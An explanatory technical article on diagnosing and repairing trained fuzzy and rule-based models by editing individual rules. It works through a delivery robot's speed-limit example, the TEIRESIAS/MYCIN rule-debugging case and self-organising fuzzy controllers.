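# Repairing a trained fuzzy or rule-based model by editing individual rules

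## How a rule-based model decides, and what a repair has to achieve

A rule-based model makes decisions using IF-THEN rules that a person can read. By 1990, engineers were using one type, fuzzy controllers, to run trains, container cranes and lifts (Lee, *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, 1990). Experts wrote the early rules by hand, but most rules now come from training, in which an algorithm fits the rules, or the numbers in them, to data.

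When a trained fuzzy or rule-based model gives a harmful output, its owners can trace the output to particular rules and repair the model by changing those rules, without retraining it. The edit is usually easy to make, but it is harder to work out what else it changed, and that depends on how the rules combine to produce an output.

### Crisp rules and decision trees

Every rule has a condition (the IF part) and a conclusion (the THEN part), which much of the literature calls the antecedent and the consequent. The simplest rules are crisp, meaning that the condition either holds or fails. An example is "IF the obstacle is closer than 5 metres AND visibility is below 3 on a ten-point scale, THEN drive no faster than 0.5 metres per second."

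Two crisp rules can apply to the same input and give different conclusions, so the model needs a way to resolve conflicts. Some models take a vote, while others put the rules in order. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (2021) describes the resulting decision list, in which the first rule whose condition holds determines the output, and a default applies when no condition holds. As *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) points out, a rule in such a list can't be interpreted without the rules ahead of it. The order also complicates repair, because narrowing one rule passes some of its inputs to later rules, whose conclusions may never have applied to inputs like these.

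A decision tree has no such conflicts. It tests the input, branches according to the result, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds a conclusion. Each path from the start to a leaf is one rule. A small example in *Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning* (2021) takes a number x1 and a true-or-false input x2. If x1 is above 0.5, the answer is y1. Otherwise the tree tests x2, and the answer is y1 if x2 is true and y2 if it is false. This tree has three leaves, so it has three rules. Exactly one rule applies to any input because, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) explains, a tree typically divides the possible inputs into regions that do not overlap.

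Changing the conclusion at one leaf therefore changes the output for every input that ends there, and for no other input. This makes the consequences easy to list, but the edit can't target only the inputs the model got wrong. If the old conclusion was wrong for a tenth of the leaf's inputs, the new one also applies to the other nine tenths, where the old one was right.

Another drawback of crisp boundaries is that they can make a moving machine's speed jump, which fuzzy rules prevent. With a crisp boundary at 5 metres, obstacles at 4.99 and 5.01 metres can produce very different speeds, though the two situations are practically the same.

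### Fuzzy sets, firing strengths and shares

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. Something can belong partly to a fuzzy set, with a membership degree anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary set allows only full membership or none. Lee uses road speed as an example. "Slow" means below about 40 miles per hour, "moderate" means close to 55 and "fast" means above about 70, and a speed in between can belong partly to two of these sets. The degree to which a speed is "not slow" is 1 minus the degree to which it is slow. A membership degree measures how well a word fits a speed that is known exactly, so it is not a probability.

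A fuzzy rule uses words such as "far" and "poor" in its condition, as in IF distance is far AND visibility is poor, THEN the limit is 2 metres per second. The degree to which an input satisfies the whole condition is the rule's firing strength. The model computes it by combining the separate membership degrees. TU Delft's course text *SC4081 Knowledge Based Control Systems* lists the common ways to do this, including taking the smallest degree (the minimum) and multiplying the degrees (the product). If a distance is far to degree 0.6 and visibility is poor to degree 0.3, the firing strength is 0.3 by the minimum and 0.18 by the product. Trained models mostly use the product, which better suits the calculus used in training.

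Several rules usually fire at once, each to its own degree, and the model averages their conclusions. Write wᵢ for the firing strength of rule i and cᵢ for its conclusion, here a single number. The rule's share is its firing strength divided by the sum over all rules, and the output y is the average of the conclusions weighted by the shares:

shareᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

y = share₁ × c₁ + share₂ × c₂ + … + shareₙ × cₙ

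or, more briefly, y = Σ shareᵢ × cᵢ. The shares always add up to 1. Engineers call this a zero-order Takagi-Sugeno model, after Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno, who proposed the general form in 1985 according to IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model*. In the general form each conclusion is a formula in the inputs, usually a linear one. "Zero-order" means that the formula has shrunk to a constant.

Because firing strengths are divided by their sum, a rule can have a large share of the output even when its condition barely fits the input. Suppose only two rules respond to an unusual input, with firing strengths of 0.02 and 0.01. Their shares are two thirds and one third, and together they determine the output as fully as if both fitted perfectly. Many trained models use bell-shaped (Gaussian) fuzzy sets, which, as Hein, Hentschel and colleagues note in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable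 Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2017), never give a membership degree of exactly zero. In such a model some rule always fires, however unusual the input. Hostetter and Chi (2025), in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, treat this as a design problem. They want every input value to belong to at least one fuzzy set above some minimum degree, so that at least one word describes it properly. Anyone editing a rule should check its firing strength as well as its share, since a large share may only mean that no other rule covers the input.

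### A delivery robot's speed limit

A four-rule model is small enough to work through by hand. A delivery robot sets its own speed limit from two readings, the distance d to the nearest obstacle and the visibility v, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Four fuzzy sets describe them:

- far = d/10, and near = 1 − far
- good = v/10, and poor = 1 − good

A rule's firing strength is the product of the membership degrees in its conditions. The table gives the four rules and their calculations for one input, d = 6 and v = 7, where the membership degrees are 0.6 for far, 0.4 for near, 0.7 for good and 0.3 for poor.

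| Condition | Conclusion (m/s) | Firing strength at d = 6, v = 7 | Contribution to the output (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near and poor | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.06 |
| near and good | 1.0 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.28 |
| far and poor | 2.0 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.36 |
| far and good | 3.0 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 1.26 |

The contributions add up to a limit of 1.96 metres per second, a value that no single rule has as its conclusion.

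The firing strengths in the table sum to 1, and they do so for every input, because near and far sum to 1 and so do poor and good. In this model, then, a rule's share equals its firing strength. TU Delft's text shows that a model built this way interpolates between its conclusions. Multiplying out the four products gives the whole of the robot's behaviour in one line:

y = 0.5 + 0.15d + 0.05v + 0.005dv

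The limit rises steadily with distance and with visibility, from 0.5 at d = 0, v = 0 to 3.0 at d = 10, v = 10. One rule acts alone only at the four corners of the input range. At every interior point all four rules have some share, so changing any rule's conclusion moves the output there by that rule's share times the change. For example, lowering the far-poor conclusion by 1.0 lowers the limit at d = 6, v = 7 by 0.18.

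### Mamdani models, and where the rules come from

Many fuzzy models have words in their conclusions too. The pattern goes back to Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper. They turned a human operator's rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. In a Mamdani model, a conclusion such as "slow" is itself a fuzzy set. The model cuts that set off at the height of the rule's firing strength, merges the cut-off sets of all the rules, and outputs the centre of gravity of the merged shape. Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019), in *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems*, judge Mamdani models easier to interpret and Takagi-Sugeno models more accurate. Constant conclusions also suit repair better, because each rule can have its own number, whereas several Mamdani rules may share the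 word "slow", and redefining it changes all of them.

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues built both types for a drone that has to turn towards a ground vehicle (*Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*, 2026). Each model had 27 rules, one for every combination of the three words used to describe each of its three inputs. The Mamdani model served as the readable baseline. For the Takagi-Sugeno model, they fitted linear conclusions to recorded data by least squares. On held-out data, its steering angle was off by an average of 0.14 degrees. Least squares works here because, once the conditions are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the conclusions.

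Other methods train the conditions as well. A neuro-fuzzy model arranges the rule calculations in layers, like a neural network, and adjusts the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each reduce the error. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026) uses a controller of this type for vehicles that share sensor data over unreliable radio links. Its designers supply the initial rules, and training can then change their fuzzy sets and conclusions. Hein and colleagues search for the numbers with a particle swarm, a population of candidate solutions that move towards the best ones found so far. They score each candidate on a learned simulation, so the search never runs a bad controller on the real plant.

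Training can change rules in ways that affect later edits. A fuzzy set labelled "far" may shift to a different range but keep its label. Several rules can also come to cover the same region of inputs. If two near-identical rules each hold half the share in some region, editing one moves the output there by only half the intended amount. *KANFIS* (2026) counters this with a penalty on overlapping firing patterns, and it also favours short conditions on two or three inputs.

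Rules can also come from a neural network that already performs the task. In distillation, a small readable model learns to imitate a large unreadable one. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Gevaert, Peck and Saeys, 2022) distills networks trained on three standard control problems into fuzzy models with constant conclusions. Two rules were enough for each of the easier problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. On the hardest, landing a spacecraft, four rules matched the network in about half of the runs, and six did so more consistently. Fuzzy models of the same size failed at all three problems when trained on them directly. The method needs inputs that a person can interpret, so raw pixels are unsuitable.

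A decision tree can also serve as the copy of a network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils control networks into trees and cuts branches to keep them readable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds random disturbances while recording the network's behaviour, because an undisturbed run contains no recoveries from near-failure for the tree to learn. Missing those recoveries would be a serious problem for repair, since harmful outputs tend to occur near failure. Hostetter and Chi add that rules extracted by observing a network usually only approximate it. Editing the rules does not change the network, so the repair takes effect only if the rules control the machine.

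### The three demands on a repair

A repair has to correct the reported case, which is the input on which somebody noticed the harmful output. It also has to correct similar cases that have the same fault but haven't been reported, and the ones it corrects make up its reach. It must not change outputs that were already right, and any such change is a side effect.

Researchers who edit neural networks use much the same criteria. *ROSE* (2026), *HoReN* (2026) and *SCAN* (2026), three papers on correcting stored facts in large models, all score an edit on reliability (whether it corrects the prompt it was meant to fix), generality (whether it also corrects rewordings of that prompt) and locality (whether it leaves unrelated prompts unaffected). *HoReN* multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a zero on any one gives zero overall. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational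 Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) work with crisp rules that state when an automated car is operating safely. They accept a revised rule only if it reduces the mismatch that prompted the revision and every rule that agreed with the observed outcomes still does. They also warn of revisions that merely overfit those outcomes.

Overfitting is easy because correcting the reported case constrains the rules so little. Suppose the robot's operators find the limit of 2.15 at d = 8, v = 5 too fast for that visibility and want 1.75. Each "near" rule has a share of 0.1 there, and each "far" rule has a share of 0.4. The only requirement is then that 0.1 times the sum of the two "near" conclusions plus 0.4 times the sum of the two "far" conclusions equals 1.75. Infinitely many sets of four conclusions satisfy this equation. The table compares two of them, each of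 which lowers a single conclusion by 1.0.

| Input | Limit before (m/s) | Far-good lowered to 2.0 | Far-poor lowered to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 8, v = 5 (reported) | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| d = 8, v = 2 | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| d = 8, v = 0 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| d = 10, v = 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Both edits give the same output on the reported case, but lowering far-good fails elsewhere. It has no effect at zero visibility, where the complaint applies most strongly, and it lowers the limit by a full metre per second on a clear day with an open path. Overriding the output only for the exact input d = 8, v = 5 would have no side effects, but it wouldn't correct nearby cases either, so the old limit would return at d = 8.1.

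The same thing happens in trained networks. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports an attempt to repair a small network that sorts short strings of symbols. The network was trained on extra copies of the kind of input it got wrong, and in every run it learned to handle all five targeted strings. Across all 19,530 possible inputs, however, it made more mistakes than before, apparently because the repeated examples had crowded others out of the training data. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, checked for this when they repaired small networks that screen radiotherapy planning requests. For each repair, they recorded the error that remained in the faulty region and the number of requests the network decided correctly before the edit but incorrectly after it.

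To catch failures like these, testers need test inputs whose output should change after the repair, called target cases, and test inputs whose output should stay the same, called control cases. In the robot's table, the three rows at d = 8 are target cases, and the clear day is a control case.

Picking target cases requires deciding how far the fault extends, which can't be calculated from the model. Someone editing a language model can produce more target cases by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. The robot's inputs are pairs of numbers, which can't be reworded, so its operators have to state the region where their complaint holds, for instance every distance above 6 with visibility of 5 or less. If they set the visibility limit at 3 instead, they would measure a different reach for the same edit.

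A control case here is an input whose original output somebody has judged to be right, so that check has to happen before the edit. The locality score in *HoReN* compares the edited model's outputs only with the original model's, so it counts an unchanged wrong output as a success. Testers also need a tolerance for small changes in the control cases. Lowering far-poor looks harmless in the table, but at d = 10, v = 8 that rule still has a share of 0.2, and the limit drops from 2.8 to 2.6 metres per second. The operators should decide whether a change of 0.2 metres per second counts as a side effect, preferably before they see the results.

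## Finding the rules that produced the bad output

Suppose the robot's operators report another case. At d = 6 and v = 2, the robot sets its limit at 1.56 metres per second, and they judge anything above 1.0 unsafe there. To find out why the limit is so high, they can trace the output, which means listing every rule's share, conclusion and contribution for that input.

| Condition | Conclusion (m/s) | Share | Contribution to the output (m/s) | Contribution to the excess over 1.0 (m/s) |
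|---|---|---|---|---|
| near and poor | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| near and good | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| far and poor | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.96 | +0.48 |
| far and good | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | +0.24 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.56 | +0.56 |

The last column is the rule's share times the difference between its conclusion and 1.0. Because the shares sum to 1, these figures add up to the excess, and they are more informative than the plain contributions. The near-poor rule contributes 0.16 to the output, but it lowers the limit because its conclusion is below the safe speed. If it were deleted, the other three rules would make up the whole output and the limit would rise to 2.06. Deleting far-poor, the largest contributor, would lower the limit only to 1.15, which is still too fast.

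### Why the largest contributor may be sound

Far-poor is the first rule to suspect because it contributes most of the excess. It is also the only rule whose conclusion could be changed to correct this case without editing the others. Lowering that conclusion from 2.0 to 0.83 brings the limit down to 1.0, whereas any other rule's conclusion would have to be a negative speed.

But a large contribution means only that the rule had a large share, a high conclusion or both. At d = 6, v = 7, for example, the far-good rule contributed 1.26 of the 1.96 metres per second, and nobody complained about that output.

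At least two other explanations fit the trace equally well. The definition of "far" may be too broad, since a distance of 6 counts as far to degree 0.6. If "far" began at d = 5 and reached full membership at d = 10, a distance of 6 would be far only to degree 0.2, and the same four conclusions would give a limit of 0.92. Or the sensor may have measured through a glass door that stood at d = 2. The existing rules would also have given 0.92 with a correct reading, so in that case none of them needs changing.

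### Telling the faults apart

The operators should check the readings before they suspect any rule. A second sensor or camera footage can confirm where the obstacle was. The operators can also work out how wrong a reading would have to be to explain the output. At v = 2, the limit falls to 1.0 only when d is 2.5 or less, so the distance reading would have to be off by at least 3.5. An error in the visibility reading alone can't explain the output, because at d = 6 the limit is 1.4 even with no visibility. This is a counterfactual explanation, one of four kinds that *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) uses to help people find faults in rules.

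Bad readings can make a controller fail even if it otherwise works. In *A New Efficient Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Control (SOFLC) Algorithm*, Lu and Mahfouf (2005) simulated the automatic dosing of a muscle relaxant. Their controller failed when they added 5% noise to the measured relaxation, mainly because the noise corrupted its reading of how fast the relaxation was changing. To address this, they smoothed the readings by fitting a curve to recent measurements.

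The safe limit of 1.0 needs checking too, because it is somebody's judgement. It deserves more trust if it is based on measured stopping distances, or if a second person arrives at a similar figure without seeing the robot's output. It deserves less if it contradicts other limits the operators have accepted. If they have already accepted 1.4 at d = 6, v = 0, where visibility is worse, that conflicts with a limit of 1.0 at v = 2. One of the two judgements is wrong, and editing a rule won't show which one.

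A missing rule is harder to spot because it leaves no entry in the trace. The robot's four rules cover every combination of its words, so any gap must concern something they don't mention, such as a wet floor. Two cases with the same readings but different right answers reveal this kind of gap. If 1.56 is safe at d = 6, v = 2 on a dry floor but unsafe on a wet one, no change to the four conclusions can give the right answer in both cases. Larger models can also have gaps within the range of their inputs. In such a gap, every rule has a low firing strength, whatever its share.

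If the readings, the standard and the coverage are all sound, the fault is probably in a rule's conclusion or its condition. The best way to tell which is to check an input where only the suspected rule acts. For far-poor, that input is d = 10, v = 0, where the robot drives at exactly 2.0. If the operators find 2.0 too fast even there, the conclusion is wrong. If they are content with it, the conclusion is right, but the condition is too broad and gives the rule too large a share at shorter distances.

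The pattern of errors across distances gives the same information. If the far-poor rule's conclusion is wrong, the error at v = 2 grows steadily with distance and is greatest at d = 10. If "far" begins too early, the error peaks around d = 5 and disappears at d = 10. In a trained model whose fuzzy sets overlap heavily, a rule may never act alone, so the operators have to use the inputs where its share is highest, and the answer will be less certain.

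Gathering several failures also helps the operators avoid settling on one rule too early. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) describes how programmers compare failed tests with passed ones to find code that runs in most of the failures and seldom otherwise. All four of the robot's rules fire at almost every input, so the operators would have to compare the rules' shares instead. Far-poor has a share of 0.48 at d = 6, v = 2 and 0.64 at d = 8, v = 2, but only 0.18 at d = 6, v = 7 and none on a clear day with an open path. If the robot is too fast in the first two cases and right in the last two, the comparison points to far-poor, but it does not show whether the rule's condition or its conclusion is wrong.

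The robot's "far" might begin somewhat too early, and the far-poor conclusion might also be somewhat too high. Editing only one of them could bring the reported case down to 1.0, but the edit would have to overshoot, making the limit wrong at other inputs. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), which locates faults in C programs and electronic circuits, gives a similar example of a program with several faulty lines that stays broken when only some are corrected.

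### TEIRESIAS and the rule that wasn't there

Software can lead an expert through questions like these. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program for correcting the rules of MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. MYCIN reasoned backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked for rules that concluded which organism it was, then for rules that could determine whether the first rules' conditions held. TEIRESIAS kept a detailed record of these steps so it could retrace them with the expert afterwards.

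In Davis's example, MYCIN listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a patient's infection. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and said two other bacteria were missing from the list. TEIRESIAS dealt with the incorrect answer first and displayed Rule 184, which had produced it. This rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when an organism has a certain shape, staining and use of oxygen, and its broader category is unknown.

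The expert judged the rule correct but said that its condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have been able to work out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have established that category and marked the clause that had kept each one from firing. The expert considered both rules correct and agreed that neither should have fired for this patient, so the remaining explanation was a missing rule.

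The expert supplied a new rule, which corrected three errors when TEIRESIAS ran the case again. MYCIN could now conclude the category, so Rule 184 no longer fired. Another rule, which needed the category, fired instead and named both missing bacteria.

Rule 184 produced the bad output, but it was sound. The fault was a missing rule earlier in the chain of reasoning, which should have supplied a fact. Deleting Rule 184 would have removed *Pseudomonas* from this patient's list, but the other two bacteria would still have been missing, and MYCIN would have lost a rule that the expert thought was right.

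The example doesn't establish how often the method finds real faults, because Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and chose that rule to display as many of the program's features as possible. The method also depends on the expert, who decides at every step whether a rule is correct and whether it should have fired. Deciding whether a rule should have fired is harder with fuzzy rules, because the expert has to say to what degree a distance of 6 should count as "far".

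TEIRESIAS was designed on the assumption that MYCIN applied its rules correctly. As a last resort, an expert could report that the result was wrong even though every step in the reasoning was right, which might mean a bug in the program that ran the rules. The robot's operators can similarly check how their model combines membership degrees. Taking the minimum instead of the product changes the limit at d = 6, v = 2 from 1.56 to 1.57, so using the product isn't why the robot is too fast.

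### Tracing a decision to ethical principles

Some rules encode moral considerations, and a reviewer may want to know which considerations led to a decision. Dyoub and Lisi (2026) built a trace for this purpose in *fEDM+* and applied it to a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now.

The model starts from two ratings, the severity of the patient's condition and her mental state. Three rules turn these into a risk of physical harm. Three more turn the risk into an action: accept if it is low, try later if it is medium and try now if it is high. Every rule has a certainty factor, a number from 0 to 1 that scales its effect. It also has tags for the principles it reflects, which are autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm).

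When the robot chooses an action a, the trace lists the rules that fired for it. The score of a principle p is a sum over those rules r that carry its tag:

Score(p, a) = Σ μᵣ × CFᵣ

Here μᵣ is the rule's firing strength and CFᵣ is its certainty factor. Suppose a patient is at medium risk. The rule that assigns medium risk is tagged beneficence, and the rule for trying again later is tagged both beneficence and autonomy. Each has a certainty factor of 0.7. If they fire at 0.8 and 0.5, beneficence scores 0.56 + 0.35 = 0.91 and autonomy scores 0.35. A reviewer would read this as a decision made mainly for the patient's good, with some weight on her right to refuse.

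That reading needs care, because the scores depend on how people tagged the rules. A rule with two tags adds its full weight to both principles, so adding a tag raises a score without changing any decision. All the rules that lead to trying again now carry the same two tags, beneficence and nonmaleficence, so they add equally to both scores whatever the patient's condition, and a reviewer can't tell which principle mattered more. Dyoub and Lisi acknowledge that the rules and tags rest on expert judgement. A high score shows that rules with a given tag fired strongly, not that the principle justifies the action.

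The scores also can't show what the rule base leaves out, since the sum covers only rules that fired. Dyoub and Lisi found such a gap by comparing their rules with those that a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board would expect. All three sets of expected rules considered the long-term consequences of going without the medicine, which the robot's rules never mentioned. Software can search a rule base for contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules without being given the right answers, but finding a wrong decision requires an expected decision to compare it with.

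A trace also doesn't show why a rule was written. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that MYCIN's rules often left out causes that experts took for granted. One rule recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, for serious *Pseudomonas* infections. It didn't mention that the two drugs work better in combination, so an editor who didn't know this might remove one as unnecessary. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1985) proposed recording the justification for each rule so that a system could trace a failure past the rule to the belief that supported it.

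Learned rules usually have no such justification. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) cautions that a fuzzy IF-THEN rule expresses a correlation in the data more than a logical deduction. If the robot had learned its far-poor conclusion from recorded drives, 2.0 might only be about the speed people drove in fog, and the trace would look the same whether or not they were driving safely.

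### When the harm comes later

All of these traces start from the input that produced the bad output. In control, people often notice the harm only later, when the inputs have changed. Suppose the robot sets its speed to 1.56 metres per second at d = 6, v = 2, can't brake in time and hits the obstacle. Just before the impact, at d = 0.5, near-poor has a share of 0.76 and far-poor has only 0.04. A trace from that moment would point to near-poor, the most cautious rule in the model, whose output was already 0.5 metres per second.

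To find the earlier decision, the operators need a record of past inputs and outputs. Procyk and Mamdani built one into the self-organising fuzzy controller they introduced in *A linguistic self-organizing process controller* (1979). In this design, a second layer evaluates the results of an ordinary Mamdani controller and corrects its rules while it runs.

*Investigations into New Algorithms for Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Control* (Ehtiawesh, 2016) describes how the second layer finds the rules to correct. At regular intervals, the controller measures the error (the gap between the actual and desired results) and the change in error. A table based on an operator's knowledge gives the correction for each combination of the two. A state buffer stores the error, the change in error and the controller's output at every sample.

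The designers estimate m, the number of samples the process takes to respond. When the result is bad at sample n, they assume that the controller's action at sample n − m was most responsible. The controller looks up the error and change of error stored for that sample, finds the rule that applied to them and adjusts that rule's conclusion. If the delivery robot took a reading twice a second and needed two seconds to slow down, m would be 4, and the operators would trace the input from four samples before the bad result.

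A single delay is a rough assumption, because the effects of an action can spread over a long time. In Lu and Mahfouf's simulation, the controller adjusts the dose once a minute, but the slowest part of the patient's response has a time constant of 34.4 minutes, which means it takes about that long to complete two thirds of a change. The patient's relaxation at any moment therefore depends on dozens of earlier doses, but the controller treats one of them as the main cause.

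The controller also corrects a rule when something outside the rules caused the bad output. Ehtiawesh and Mahfouf, in *Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Control*, tested this on a similar simulation by suddenly disturbing the patient's relaxation by 10%. The standard controller did not return to its target for nearly 150 minutes, while a version that also adapted its table of corrections recovered.

*Fuzzy control and an evaluation of the self-organizing fuzzy controller* (1989), a harsher evaluation from Virginia Tech, found that the controller was as likely to learn poor control as good control. One possible reason is that it changed rules that hadn't caused the bad output, though it also needed careful tuning of its other settings.

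Operators who have a simulation can replay the recorded run with only the suspected action changed and see whether the harm still occurs, instead of relying on an assumed delay. If the robot still hits the obstacle after choosing the slower 1.0 at d = 6, correcting that choice alone would not have prevented the collision, and the operators should look at other samples or at the brakes.

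## Changing the numbers in the responsible rules

After tracing the fault to the rules, the operators have to choose new numbers for them. At d = 6, v = 2 the robot's speed limit is 1.56 metres per second and should be 1.0, so the output has to change by e = −0.56. They can edit either the rules' conclusions or the fuzzy sets in the conditions. Conclusions are easier to edit because changing one changes the output in direct proportion.

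### Three ways to change the conclusions

Changing a conclusion has no effect on any rule's firing strength, so the shares stay the same. If the conclusion of each rule i changes by Δcᵢ, the output changes by

Δy = Σ shareᵢ × Δcᵢ

The repair needs Δy to equal e. Many different edits achieve this, so the operators also need a reason to prefer one of them.

The most direct edit changes one rule and leaves the rest alone. The sum then has only one term, which gives

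Δcᵢ = e / shareᵢ

For far-poor, the change is −0.56 / 0.48 = −1.167, which gives the conclusion of 0.83 found earlier. The other three rules have smaller shares, so they would need larger changes, which would make their conclusions negative.

The operators could instead spread the change over all four rules and keep the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Changing a rule with twice the share moves the output twice as far, and the squared changes are smallest when each conclusion changes in proportion to its rule's share. Substituting Δcᵢ = k × shareᵢ into the equation gives the value of k, and then

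Δcᵢ = e × shareᵢ / (share₁² + share₂² + … + shareₙ²)

The squared shares sum to 0.3536, so the conclusion of far-poor falls by 0.760, near-poor by 0.507, far-good by 0.190 and near-good by 0.127. Gradient descent on this one case would reach the same values, because each step also changes the conclusions in proportion to the shares. But near-poor's conclusion is now −0.007, an impossible speed.

Another option is to change every conclusion by e. Because the shares sum to 1, this changes the output by exactly e, and the shares don't need to be calculated.

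| | Before (m/s) | Far-poor only | Spread by share | Equal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near and poor | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| near and good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| far and poor | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| far and good | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.44 |
| Limit at d = 6, v = 2 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of these edits is the smallest by some measure, so aiming to "change as little as possible" doesn't determine which one to choose. Editing far-poor alone gives the smallest sum of changes (1.17, against 1.58 for the spread and 2.24 for the shift). The spread gives the smallest sum of squares, and the shift keeps the largest change to any one number smallest, at 0.56.

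The equal shift is the worst of the three for this robot. All four rules are active at almost every input, so it lowers the limit by 0.56 everywhere, even on a clear day with an open path. It does little to correct any particular rule. Editing far-poor alone slows the robot elsewhere only in proportion to that rule's share, and people have only one changed rule to review.

If the operators still prefer to spread the change, they can avoid the negative speed by leaving out near-poor, which was already lowering the limit. Applying the same formula to the other three rules gives conclusions of 0.82 for near-good, 0.93 for far-poor and 2.73 for far-good, and the limit is again 1.0.

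### Controllers that correct their own conclusions

Procyk and Mamdani's self-organising controller makes edits of this kind while it runs. When the result at sample n is bad, the controller goes back to the action m samples earlier and replaces the rule

IF the error is E(n − m) and the change in error is CE(n − m), THEN the output is U(n − m)

with one that has the same condition and the conclusion U(n − m) + P(n). Here E is the error, CE is the change in error, and P(n) is the correction from the controller's table. As Ehtiawesh and Mahfouf explain, a process with several inputs and outputs needs one more step, in which a model of the process converts the desired change in the results into a change in each input. With a single input and output, the designers simply set this conversion to 1.

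The quality of the corrections depends on the table, which somebody has to write. In 1994, Park, Kandel and Langholz called the procedure "heuristic and still subjective". In Ehtiawesh and Mahfouf's simulation of muscle relaxation, a version that adapted the table as it ran had a total absolute error 18% lower than the fixed-table version, even without the sudden disturbance. It also needed 15 rules instead of 21. The size of the correction therefore matters as well as the choice of rule.

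Layne and Passino (1996), in *Fuzzy Model Reference Learning Control*, replaced the table with an explicit description of how the machine ought to respond. At every sample, their controller goes through five steps:

1. A reference model calculates what the machine's output should be by now. For a simulated rocket, the reference model was a smooth approach to the requested speed, closing the remaining gap at a rate of 20% per second.
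2. The controller measures the difference between this ideal output and the actual one, and how fast the difference is changing.
3. A second set of fuzzy rules, the fuzzy inverse model, converts these two numbers into p, the amount by which the previous action should have been different.
4. The controller finds the active set, which consists of every rule whose firing strength was above zero when it chose that action.
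5. It adds p to the conclusion of each rule in the active set and leaves all other rules unchanged.

The fuzzy inverse model only has to be roughly right. It contains judgements such as "if the output matches the ideal but is starting to rise above it, reduce the action a little", and it doesn't require equations describing the machine.

The last step shifts the conclusion of every active rule by the same amount, as in the robot example. Layne and Passino's rules have symmetric fuzzy sets as conclusions instead of single numbers, but moving the centres of those sets by p still changes the output for the earlier input by exactly p. In their worked example, four rules are active, with conclusions centred on 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A correction of 0.1 moves these centres to 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

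The shift does less damage in their controllers than in the robot because each of the controllers' rules covers a much narrower range of inputs. Each input has 11 fuzzy sets, and at most two of them overlap at any value, so no more than 4 of the 121 rules are active at once. The correction stays in one small part of the rule base, so the controller keeps what it has learned elsewhere.

Narrow rules have their own drawback, because correcting one leaves its neighbours unchanged. Suppose the robot's designers had used 11 triangular fuzzy sets for each reading, centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 10. With suitable conclusions, those 121 rules would give exactly the same limits as the original four. Only one rule would be active at d = 6, v = 2, and lowering its conclusion from 1.56 to 1.0 would correct the reported case without affecting any distance beyond 7. But the limit at d = 5, v =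 2 would still be 1.40, so the robot would slow down at 6 metres from an obstacle and then speed up as it got closer.

A controller that corrects itself at every sample can fix a dip like this as soon as a bad result appears. Layne and Passino started their controllers with every conclusion at zero and let them learn while running. One controlled a rocket that began at 15,000 kilograms and burned 100 kilograms of fuel per second. The right action for a given error kept changing as the rocket got lighter, but its speed stayed close to the reference model's. A simulated two-link robot arm also followed its reference, almost perfectly at the first joint. But Layne and Passino had no proof that the method converges or stays stable, and they warned that their procedure for setting its scaling factors might make some processes unstable.

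*Novel Quadrotor Manipulation System* (Khalifa, 2013) applied the method to a simulated four-rotor drone with an arm, which picked up a 150-gram load after 15 seconds and put it down 50 seconds later. A conventional controller, which used the equations of motion to cancel the drone's nonlinear behaviour, became unstable when the drone picked up the load and didn't recover after the drone released it. A fuzzy controller with fixed rules handled the load but failed to keep the drone on its path when it moved to a different operating region. The learning controller kept the drone on its path throughout.

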